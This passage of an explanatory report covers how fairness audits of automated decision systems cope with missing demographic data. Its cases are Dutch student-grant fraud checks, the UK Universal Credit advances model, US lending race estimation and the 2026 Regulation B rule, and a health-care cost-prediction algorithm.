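| Stage in 2014 | Likelihood for students with a non-European background, compared with students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| The rule rated them high risk | 2.0 times |
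| An employee selected them for a check | 6.2 times |
| They had a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times |

Most of the disparity arose after the algorithm had rated students' risk. Employees selected 2,810 students for checks, 63% of whom had a non-European background. Even among students the algorithm had rated high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin. The auditors saw no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. They thought the written instructions might be responsible, because these excluded student housing from home visits and treated registration at a relative's address as a reason for a visit. However, finding the cause was outside the auditors' remit.

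In the last two rows of the table, one group is 6.2 times as likely to be selected but only 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that finds nothing, which means inspectors cleared its selected members about half as often. Misuse may have been more common in that group, or inspectors may have accepted weaker evidence against it. Erasmus Magazine notes that a few conversations with neighbours were sometimes enough. Checks on a large random sample of students would have helped to settle this, but DUO's random samples were too small.

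### How three ordinary variables carried origin

The statistics also showed which inputs acted as proxies. In 2014, 63% of students at the lowest vocational levels had a non-European background, compared with 13% at university. The share was over 40% among students who lived within a kilometre of their parents and 11% among those who lived more than 50 kilometres away. The rule gave points for vocational education and for living close to parents, so both variables raised the scores of students with a non-European background.

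Age worked in the opposite direction, because the rule gave older students fewer points and 43% of students aged 25 or older had a non-European background. If DUO had removed age from the rule because it seemed unfair, the gap by origin would probably have grown, and without origin data nobody at DUO would have known.

By 2019, almost all new grants went to vocational students, and the rule was slightly less likely to rate students with a non-European background as high risk (0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin). Many of the students with a non-European background were refugees or other immigrants whose parents had no known address. DUO could not calculate a distance for these students, so the rule gave them a score of zero and put them in an "unknown" category. Students born in the Netherlands to non-European parents were still over-represented in the high-risk categories. Employees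 still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

A subgroup audit of the rule alone that used a single label for everyone of non-European background would therefore have found nothing wrong in 2019. The auditors needed to separate immigrants from the children of immigrants, and to follow students through the later stages of the process, to find the problem.

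In October 2024 a Dutch court ruled that evidence is invalid if it comes from a checking process that indirectly discriminates. Two weeks later the minister announced EUR 61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students, about EUR 6,000 each.

### Could clustering have found it without origin data?

Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work at Algorithm Audit, went back to the DUO data to see whether software could have detected the problem earlier. They used bias-aware clustering, which groups people by whatever characteristics are on file and looks for a group that the system treats differently.

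1. Choose a bias metric, a number for each student that reflects how the system treated them. Here it is 1 if the rule rated the student high risk and 0 if it did not, so a cluster's average is the share of its students at high risk.
2. Put all the students in one cluster.
3. Find the cluster in which the metric varies most. If a share p of a cluster is high risk, the standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half.
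4. Split that cluster in two. The program describes each half by its most common type of education, age band and distance band, and puts each student in the half that matches them on more of these.
5. Keep the split if both halves are above a minimum size and at least one has an average at least as high as the original cluster's.
6. Go back to step 3, skipping clusters already tried, until no more splits are possible.

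The condition on averages in step 5 never blocks a split, because the average of the whole always lies between the averages of its two parts. In practice, the minimum cluster size determines when splitting stops. The researchers tried minimums from 5,000 to 30,000 students and kept the one that separated the clusters best.

The algorithm looks for clusters that differ, so it will tend to find some even in random data. To guard against this, the researchers formed the clusters with 80% of the students and tested the differences on the other 20%. They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With three clusters, the threshold is about 1.7%. In their simulations, the two precautions together prevented false alarms.

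The algorithm returned three clusters for 2014.

| Students in the cluster | Number | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| More often vocational, living closer to parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |
| More often in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| All at university, typically far from parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |

The differences in high-risk ratings held up in the 20% of data kept for testing. The last column is the researchers' estimate for each cluster, not output from the algorithm. They based it on Statistics Netherlands figures for the share of students with a non-European background in each combination of education, age and distance.

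This is weaker evidence for clustering than it looks, because the algorithm built its clusters from the same three variables that set the score. The rule was designed to give high scores to vocational students who lived near their parents and low scores to university students who lived far away, so anyone with the scoring table could have predicted roughly which cluster would come out worst. The significance test confirms that the rule scored students as designed.

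The finding that the rule fell more heavily on students with a non-European background depended entirely on the outside statistics, because the clusters alone could not show it. If students of every origin had been spread evenly over all types of education, ages and distances, the rule would have treated every origin alike, but the algorithm would still have returned the same three clusters, with 50%, 19% and 3% at high risk.

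The clusters are also coarse. If everyone in a cluster had the same chance of a high-risk rating, the estimated shares would imply that students with a non-European background were about 1.5 times as likely as other students to get one. In the full statistics, they were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin, even though those statistics included students with unknown distances, who could never be rated high risk.

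Holstege and colleagues left those students out of the clustering, which matters most for 2019, when they were more than a fifth of the total. In the worst cluster that year, 46% of students were rated high risk and an estimated 36% had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 14% in the other cluster. This looks similar to the 2014 result, although across all students the rule rated those with a non-European background high risk slightly less often.

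The analysis also covered only the rule's ratings, so it could not detect the much larger disparity in the manual selection. It could not compare error rates across the whole population either, because DUO had reviewed only 3,179 students and nobody knew whether the rest were entitled to their grants.

Clustering may be more useful for a model with hundreds of inputs, whose developers don't already know whom it flags. A description such as "vocational students who live near their parents" could also prompt an official who knows Dutch education to ask about the students' origin. Holstege and colleagues present the tool only as a starting point for human experts and say that it cannot establish discrimination by itself.

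### Universal Credit advances: a model with partial records

Universal Credit is a British benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment, and they repay it later. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to require a face-to-face appointment before giving an advance. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports an estimated 100,000 fraudulent claims, worth between £98 million and £147 million, within about 18 months of the department starting to accept requests online. In 2021 the department introduced a machine-learning model to screen requests for advances.

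The official transparency record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a model trained on the outcomes of past advance requests. The model uses the details of a new claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent, and it refers the riskiest requests to an employee, who decides whether to pay. The department mixes in other requests as a control group and does not show the employee the risk ratings or which requests the model chose. It withholds most technical details, including descriptions of the data, saying they could help fraudsters.

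The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used freedom of information law to obtain the department's February 2024 assessment of the model's fairness. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the department found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in both referrals and their outcomes. It blacked out which age groups and nationalities the model referred more often. It had not analysed race, sex, sexual orientation or religion, but said it had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment" because its safeguards applied to everyone.

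DWP published a second assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), in July 2025 with the figures included. It covers the year to March 2025 and compares how often the model referred each group's requests and how often those referrals were "correct", meaning that the employee refused the advance. On either measure, a value of 1 means that the group had the same rate as its comparison group.

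| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 or over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
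| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The extreme figure for people aged 66 or over is weak evidence because it comes from an unusual group that makes up about 0.1% of the data. Most people that age can't claim Universal Credit except through a younger partner or a transfer from an older benefit.

The department reasons that fraud may be more common among some groups' requests, so different referral rates are not necessarily unfair. It therefore checks whether the groups it refers more often also have more correct referrals. Younger claimants were referred more often and more of those referrals were correct, which the department counts as a good outcome. Claimants over 44 were referred more often but fewer of those referrals were correct, and the department concedes that for them the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect".

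The department also counts the result for couples as good because both of their figures are below 1, but this ignores how far apart the figures are. If couples had 0.83 times as many referrals per request as single claimants, and these were 0.24 times as likely to be correct, then employees confirmed fraud in couples' requests about a fifth as often. For each fraudulent request it caught in each group, the model referred about four times as many couples as single claimants.

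Nationality raises a different problem, because the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, even though its referrals were correct about as often for both groups. Non-UK nationals were therefore also more than twice as likely to have a request referred and then approved. The practical harm was probably small for most of them, since the median delay was one day. But a day matters more to someone who needs an advance to pay for food, and the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took.

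Both measures also rely on the employee's decision. If employees refused honest requests from one group more often, the department would count those mistaken refusals as correct referrals.

The department planned to retrain the model to reduce the disparities in age and nationality, then measure them again.

### Why most characteristics could not be tested

British equality law lists nine protected characteristics, including age, race, sex, religion, disability and marriage. The department tested only age in the 2025 assessment. It explained that nationality is not a protected characteristic in its own right, that being part of a couple is not the same as being married, and that people can report an illness without meeting the legal definition of a disability.

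Claimants can choose whether to answer questions about the other characteristics. The department analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people give a usable answer, and fewer than 70% of the people the model had flagged as high risk did. Age was available because everyone has to give a date of birth.

Missing answers can change the disparity that an audit measures. Suppose a group makes up 10% of applicants, and the model flags 1,000 applicants. Of those, 600 state their ethnicity, and 84 of the 600, or 14%, belong to the group. That suggests the model flags the group too often. But if none of the 400 who did not answer belong to the group, its share of flagged applicants is 8.4%, and the model flags it less often than average. If all 400 belong to it, the share is 48.4%.

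Even with a 70% response rate, the same 14% among 700 answers would mean the true share could lie anywhere between 9.8% and 39.8%. The threshold is a reasonable convention, but data do not suddenly become reliable on reaching it. The department could have published the incomplete figures with a range like this one, which would at least have ruled out the most extreme disparities.

It might also try the Dutch approach and ask the national statistics office to match claims to census answers on ethnicity. This would probably be harder than it was for DUO, because fraudsters may give false details, which would prevent matching for many of the claims that matter most.

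### The dispute over whether the model can be tested

Amnesty International told a parliamentary committee that the department "may have effectively created algorithmic systems that are untestable for discrimination". Amnesty argued that the department was using the gap in its data as an excuse for not meeting its legal duty to ensure equal treatment. Trendall, who reports the submission, also quotes the department's general defence of the model, which is that it is three times better at identifying fraud risk, that people always make the final decision, and that safeguards protect genuine claimants.

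The department found disparities by age and nationality and promised to act on them, so "untestable" is too strong for those attributes. The word is still a fair description for race, sex and religion, although better response rates or linked records could change that.

The Dutch case also gives some reason to doubt that human review is enough, because DUO's employees made the final selection and widened the disparity considerably. The British safeguards are better in one respect, since employees do not see the score or know why they received a case. But they can see the claimant's details, and without the missing labels nobody can check whether refusals differ between ethnic groups.

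The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens living in Britain after Brexit, looked into complaints about nationality. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (6 August 2026), the IMA reported that it had seen classified information and was satisfied that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model". It concluded that European citizens covered by the Brexit agreements faced no increased risk of disadvantage, and took no further action.

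That assurance is about the model's inputs, and DUO could truthfully have given the same one, since origin was never an input to its rule. The department's figures show that the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, so if nationality is not an input, other variables are probably acting as proxies for it. The published figures don't separate European citizens from other foreigners. The IMA may have seen evidence that European citizens are referred less often than other foreigners, but outsiders can't check this because the evidence is classified.

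The July 2025 assessment still appears to be the latest on the model's fairness. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July and published in September, concerns an "effectiveness assessment" of the model, and how well a model finds fraud overall is separate from how it treats each group. Trendall reports that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests.

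In October 2026 a member of parliament asked how often AI models referred claims for investigation, broken down by protected characteristic. The minister's reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), contained no such figures. It said that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This wording presumably excludes the advances model because that model refers requests to an employee for a payment decision. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model, which selects existing claims for review. That model's fairness checks could have the same gaps if they rely on the same optional questions.

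### What an audit should report when labels are missing

An audit often measures a disparity and also recommends a way to reduce it, and missing labels could plausibly lead it to recommend the wrong one. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) tested this with US census survey data on four prediction tasks, including income and employment. For each task, an automated audit compared an ordinary model with four methods of reducing disparities by race and sex, and recommended one of the five. Tomar then hid between 20% and 100% of the race and sex labels and ran the audit again.

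Hiding labels changed the recommended remedy in 37.3% of cases. When Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different random seed, the recommendation changed more often, in 53.8% of cases, so the choice of remedy was unstable even with no labels missing.

With no labels, the audit's recommendation changed in 60.2% of cases, but some of these changes made no difference to the predictions. Two of the remedies need labels to have any effect, and without them they produced exactly the same model as no remedy. The audit broke such ties alphabetically, so it could recommend a different method that made identical predictions. Counting identical models as one reduced the figure to 43.7%.

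These results offer limited reassurance about the British model. Tomar withheld the labels only from the remedies. The audit used the complete set to measure disparities and choose between methods, and the DWP lacks labels at that stage. The reruns also drew partly different samples of people, so their results varied more than they would have on identical data.

One method in the experiment set a different cut-off for each group to equalize their error rates. It narrowed the gaps, but only by making the model worse for everyone. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points both for the whole population and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. An auditor who reported only the gaps would have called this an improvement.

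Tomar proposes that auditors always disclose nine things. Three concern the choice of remedy: which methods they compared, what rule they used to choose between them, and which methods made identical predictions. Three help readers judge the figures: how much the results change on a rerun, how many labels were available, and whether some groups were more likely to have missing labels. The other three show who is worst affected: the gaps for combinations of characteristics, which group is served worst, and the accuracy for that group.

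Most of this requires no new data. The DWP had data only on age, so it could not have reported on combinations of protected characteristics, but it could have said more about the missing answers. It disclosed that fewer than 70% of flagged claimants gave a usable answer, without giving the exact percentage.

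## Consumer lending in the United States: estimating race because lenders may not record it

The British benefits department asks claimants about their ethnicity but gets too few answers. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking applicants for credit cards, car loans and other non-mortgage credit about their race. But mortgage lenders must ask and report the answers to the government.

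The United States therefore has race labels for evaluating mortgage lending but not credit card lending. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of what is lost when auditors have to estimate race from names and addresses, though mortgages and credit cards also differ in many other ways.

### What each market allows people to find

Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, lenders report each application's location and outcome along with the applicant's race, ethnicity and sex. The government publishes most of this, so anyone can count refusals by group. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) used about 17 million usable applications from 2011 and 2012. The labels are not perfect. If somebody applies in person and declines to answer, the loan officer has to record their race from their appearance and surname.

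The public files leave out credit scores, so they can show a gap in refusals but not whether lenders treated similar applicants alike. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential data that included credit scores. Differences in recorded risk factors, such as credit scores and debts, explained most of the gap in refusals between white and minority applicants. The remaining gap was 1 to 2 percentage points, and the researchers thought risk factors missing from their data explained at least part of it. An auditor who had to guess each applicant's race would struggle to detect a gap that small.

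Card and car lenders are also forbidden to discriminate by race, but they have no records of applicants' race. They may ask applicants to volunteer it for a compliance test, provided that the answer does not affect the decision. In practice, regulators have mostly relied on estimates. According to Chen and colleagues, one such estimate helped support a $98 million fine against a major car lender. The case was controversial, partly because other researchers had tested the same method on mortgage applications and found that it exaggerated disparities. That test was possible only because mortgage lenders record applicants' race.

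### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines two sets of census figures: how people with a given surname divide between racial groups, and how each group is spread across the country. The formula is

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race).

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "proportional to". The analyst calculates the product for every group, then divides each product by the sum of the products so the probabilities add up to 100%.

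Suppose the people with a certain surname are split equally between groups A and B, and an applicant with that surname lives in an area where 0.02% of all group A members and 0.005% of all group B members live.

1. The surname alone gives each group a probability of 50%.
2. For group A, multiply 0.5 by 0.0002 to get 0.0001.
3. For group B, multiply 0.5 by 0.00005 to get 0.000025.
4. The total is 0.000125. Dividing by it gives 80% for group A and 20% for group B.

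If 100,000 members of each group have the surname, about 20 from group A and 5 from group B live in the area, so group A makes up 20 of the 25, or 80%.

The area could still have more residents from group B. If group A has 40 million members nationally and group B has 200 million, the area contains 8,000 people from group A and 10,000 from group B. The surname is proportionally much more common in group A, which outweighs group B's majority in the area.

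The formula assumes that surname and place are independent within each group. In the example, members of group A with this surname must be as likely to live in the area as other members of group A. The assumption fails if, for instance, families with the same surname settled together. The method can also give a wrong estimate when someone takes a spouse's surname.

### How a best guess distorts the gap

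An auditor still has to use the probabilities to compare groups. A common method is to set a threshold, assign each person to their most likely group if the probability exceeds it, and drop everyone else. Chen and colleagues describe one Alabama census tract as 86% white, 10% Black, 2% Hispanic and 1% Asian or Pacific Islander. If the auditor has only addresses and sets the threshold at 80%, every applicant from that tract is classified as white.

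These mistakes would matter less if they were random, but where people live is related to whether they get loans. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two neighbourhoods of 100 applicants each. The richer one has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. But an auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group finds rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

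Chen and colleagues propose a weighted estimate instead. Each applicant from the richer neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in group A and 0.3 of a person in group B. This gives the correct gap of 40 points here because neighbours from the two groups have the same chance of approval. If their chances differ, the weighted estimate is also wrong.

The table compares three lending patterns in these neighbourhoods. In the second, another of Chen and colleagues' examples, group A's approval rates are 70% in the richer neighbourhood and 20% in the poorer one, while group B's are 80% and 30%. The third swaps the two groups' rates.

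| Lending pattern | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the neighbourhood matters | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Group B does better than its neighbours | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Group B does worse than its neighbours | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

The third pattern is the closest to what Chen and colleagues found in the mortgage data. When they hid the recorded race and estimated it from census tracts, assigning people to groups overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. (They could not use BISG itself because the public files omit surnames.)

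The threshold method was wrong mainly because it counted Black applicants as Black only if they lived in mostly Black tracts, where their approval rates were lower than those of Black applicants elsewhere. Lowering the threshold reduced the error, but Chen and colleagues warn against relying on this because the reduction came from two opposite errors partly cancelling out. Raising the threshold also left more applicants unclassified, from 6.5% at a threshold of 50% to 63% at 90%.

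Weighting should work better for a fully automated lender. If a model's decision depends only on its inputs, two applicants with the same inputs get the same decision whatever their race. Chen and colleagues show that the weighted estimate is then correct on average in large samples, provided the race estimate takes all of those inputs into account. But the census links race only to surnames and places, not to credit scores or missed payments. To estimate race from those as well, someone would need data on applicants whose race and credit histories were both known.

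### Why the answer is often a range

Chen and colleagues could measure these errors because they had the true race labels. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2020), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, asked what an auditor can conclude without those labels. The auditor has one dataset that links addresses to loan decisions and another that links addresses to race, but neither links race to decisions. Kallus and colleagues showed that many different disparities are generally consistent with both datasets, and they showed how to calculate the narrowest range that is certain to include the true disparity.

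The second lending pattern in the table shows how wide that range can be. The auditor knows that the lender approved 73 people in the richer neighbourhood and 27 in the poorer one, but not which people they were.

- To make the gap as large as possible, suppose that approvals went to group A first. Then all 70 of its members in the richer neighbourhood got loans, along with 27 in the poorer one. Group A's rate is 97% and group B's is 3%, a gap of 94 points.
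- To make it as small as possible, suppose that approvals went to group B first. Then 30 of its members in the richer neighbourhood and 27 in the poorer one got loans. Group B's rate is 57% and group A's is 43%, a gap of −14 points.

The auditor can't even tell which group the lender favoured. The range of possible gaps would be narrower if the neighbourhoods were more segregated. If each were 95% one group, with the same numbers of approvals, the gap would have to be between 36 and 56 points. Surnames also narrow the range because they divide applicants into sets that are closer to being all one group.

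More applicants would not narrow the range in the same way, because applications that don't record race can't show how race is linked to the outcome.

Newer methods get a more precise answer by adding assumptions. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, since the US tax agency does not record race either. They used two estimates that err in opposite directions if certain relationships between race, estimated race and audits hold. They checked those relationships on taxpayers whose race appeared in North Carolina's voter records. They concluded that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a wide range but a serious disparity even at the low end.

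McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, make more use of surnames. They assume that among people of the same race in the same place, with the same other recorded characteristics, the surname has no bearing on the outcome. Suppose that in one town, 80% of people with one surname belong to group A and the lender approves 72% of them. Only 20% of people with another surname belong to group A, and the lender approves 48% of those. If a and b are the two groups' approval rates,

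0.8a + 0.2b = 0.72

0.2a + 0.8b = 0.48.

The only solution is a = 80% and b = 40%, a gap of 40 points. With equal numbers of each surname, weighting would have given a gap of only about 14 points. When McCartan and colleagues tested their method on North Carolina voters, whose race is on record, it reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. The improvement may not be as large for loans. For example, Chinese and Vietnamese surnames both indicate that someone is Asian, but the method's assumption fails if the two communities have different incomes.

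### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit on Apple's new credit card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar experience. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, replied that it did not know applicants' sex or marital status when it made credit decisions.

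That reply concerned only the model's inputs, so it did not rule out a proxy for sex among them. A bank that has no record of sex also can't simply look up whether women got lower credit limits.

The New York State Department of Financial Services published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021. The department had the power to demand the bank's records, and it examined underwriting data for nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. It found no unlawful discrimination against women, whether deliberate or through disparate impact, but it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. In the individual complaints, it found that differences in credit history, income and debt explained the decisions. Lenders assess each person's own credit record, although many couples had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same terms.

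Because sex was not recorded, any comparison of women and men had to rely on estimates. This is probably less of a problem than it would be for race, because first names indicate sex much more reliably than surnames and addresses indicate race. The inquiry is therefore decent evidence that the bank did not treat women worse than men with similar finances. It doesn't settle whether credit records themselves put some women at a disadvantage, such as those who spent years using a card in their husband's name.

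### The 2026 rule

For almost fifty years, a lending practice could be illegal under Regulation B because of its effects, which lawyers call disparate-impact liability. If a neutral practice disproportionately harmed a protected group, the lender needed a legitimate business reason for it, and could still be liable if a less harmful practice would have worked as well. Such claims usually begin with a statistical comparison of groups, so lenders had a strong reason to make the comparison themselves.

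The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed this provision in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published on 22 April and effective from 21 July. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for an "effects test". A neutral criterion that acts as a proxy is illegal only if the lender designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on a protected characteristic. A machine-learning model can find a proxy that nobody knows about, so this prohibition will rarely cover the discrimination that is hardest to see.

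The Bureau argues mainly from the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The Bureau reads this phrase as referring only to the lender's reasons. The Fair Housing Act forbids actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, which refers to consequences, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Act covers disparate impact partly because of that phrase. The Bureau also says the old credit regulation was based entirely on congressional reports and not on the text of the law.

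The Bureau also argues that the threat of liability encourages lenders to take race into account. To protect themselves, lenders have to analyse outcomes by group and may then adjust their policies to balance the results, which the Bureau thinks could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It adds that liability may discourage new methods, including AI models that could expand access to credit.

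The Bureau's argument tends to conflate measuring a policy's effects by race with using race to decide an application. Its concern is more plausible when a lender changes a policy to alter the racial balance of its approvals. But a lender that finds a cheaper or more accurate policy with a smaller racial gap can adopt it for everyone without looking at any applicant's race.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, makes the legal case against the rule in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It notes that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in the 1971 employment case that established disparate-impact liability, and that a 1976 Senate report named that case as a guide for credit. Other critics noted that the Court's 2015 decision also covered a section of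 the Fair Housing Act with no wording about effects. The Bureau replies that a nearby exemption for property appraisers made sense only if that section covered disparate impact, and that the credit law has no equivalent exemption.

The Supreme Court has never decided the question for credit, and few appeals courts have examined it closely, so courts could adopt either reading. The critics also told the Bureau that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The Bureau answered that this was a consequence of the law Congress wrote. It conceded that some consumers might be refused credit more often or pay more, but said it lacked the data to estimate how many.

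### A delay in small-business data

In 2010 Congress told lenders to collect data on small-business applicants, as mortgage lenders already did on theirs. The data would include whether women or members of minorities owned the business. In a rule published on 1 May 2026, the CFPB set the compliance date at 1 January 2028, more than 17 years after the law passed.

The new rule also changes which lenders and loans it covers, how it defines a small business and which details lenders must report, according to the official summary reproduced in congress.wiki's *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The Bureau says this will simplify the rule and improve the data. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) expects little immediate change in lenders' duties, because lawsuits and earlier delays had already held up the previous version. For now, anyone trying to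 compare outcomes still lacks the labels to do so.

### What reason lenders still have to measure

The Bureau expects lenders to save money on "creating, testing, validating, and auditing models" for disparate impact. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a summary for Congress by the government's audit office, also lists lower monitoring and litigation costs among the expected benefits, and weaker legal protection for some consumers among the drawbacks.

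Some lenders that supported the change asked the Bureau to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance. The Bureau declined, saying such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. The rule does not forbid these estimates, but a cautious lender might have wanted written confirmation, particularly from an agency that had just described racial analysis as a constitutional risk. Card and car lenders now have less reason to measure disparities, and they have no better data for doing so because the Bureau kept the restrictions on what lenders may ask.

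Berry (2026) reported in August, in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

But lenders still face some risk if they stop monitoring for disparate impact. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that lenders operating in several states can't treat the rule as permission to stop. Courts and state agencies have interpreted New York's and Illinois's own fair-lending laws as covering disparate impact, and New York's regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the federal rule was published. Individuals can also still sue under the federal Act, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a law.

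State rules are also in dispute. In September the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

Opponents have also challenged the federal rule in court. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May, arguing that the rule contradicts the Act and that the Bureau failed to properly analyse its costs and benefits. It did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed another suit in federal court in Boston. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced the suit, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd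 Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as widening the legal battle. The National Consumer Law Center represents the plaintiffs in the October case, so it criticises the rule partly as a participant in the litigation.

The Bureau thinks lenders will keep examining their policies anyway to find creditworthy customers they have overlooked, and some probably will. But a lender that measures a disparity creates a record that a state or a private plaintiff could use against it. With less to fear from federal regulators, some lenders may decide it is safer not to measure disparities.

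Mortgage lenders have less room to make that choice. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over home loans, although the housing department proposed in January to repeal its regulation on such claims. Anyone can also check the published mortgage data for racial disparities. Federal protection against unintended discrimination is therefore now weaker for card and car loans, where disparities are already hardest to detect, than for mortgages, where applicants' race is on record.

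## Health care: a cost-prediction algorithm and medical images that reveal race

American hospitals routinely record their patients' race, which credit card companies generally may not do. These records let researchers find a serious fault in a health care algorithm that never received race as an input, and then check whether a repair worked. Withholding race is harder with medical images, because deleting it from a patient's file does not remove it from the patient's X-rays.

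### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to help decide who gets one. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

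The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict their total medical costs the next year. It specifically excluded race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted costs for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The researchers had scores, health records and self-reported race for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

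The mistake was using cost as a stand-in for need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than white patients' care. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons why Black patients received less care, including transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes. The algorithm correctly predicted that hospitals would spend less on these patients, and the programme treated the lower prediction as a sign of better health.

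To see how this affected places in the programme, the researchers simulated replacing White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients from both groups at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health over the year, which no algorithm can know in advance, so a real system would probably raise the share by less.

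### Why race labels alone would have missed it

An auditor who knew every patient's race could still have approved this algorithm. The obvious test is to compare the accuracy of its predictions across groups, and they were nearly equally accurate. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The researchers found the fault only when they compared scores with illness, which required diagnoses and laboratory results as well as race. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a prediction target.

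The same figures suggest that giving the algorithm patients' race would have helped little. Black patients cost only 3% to 4% more than White patients with the same score, so including race in the cost model would have raised Black patients' scores only slightly.

Obermeyer and colleagues changed the prediction target instead. They trained three new models in the same way, all without race, and looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

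| What the model predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. It also selected sicker patients, but missed some of the most expensive ones.

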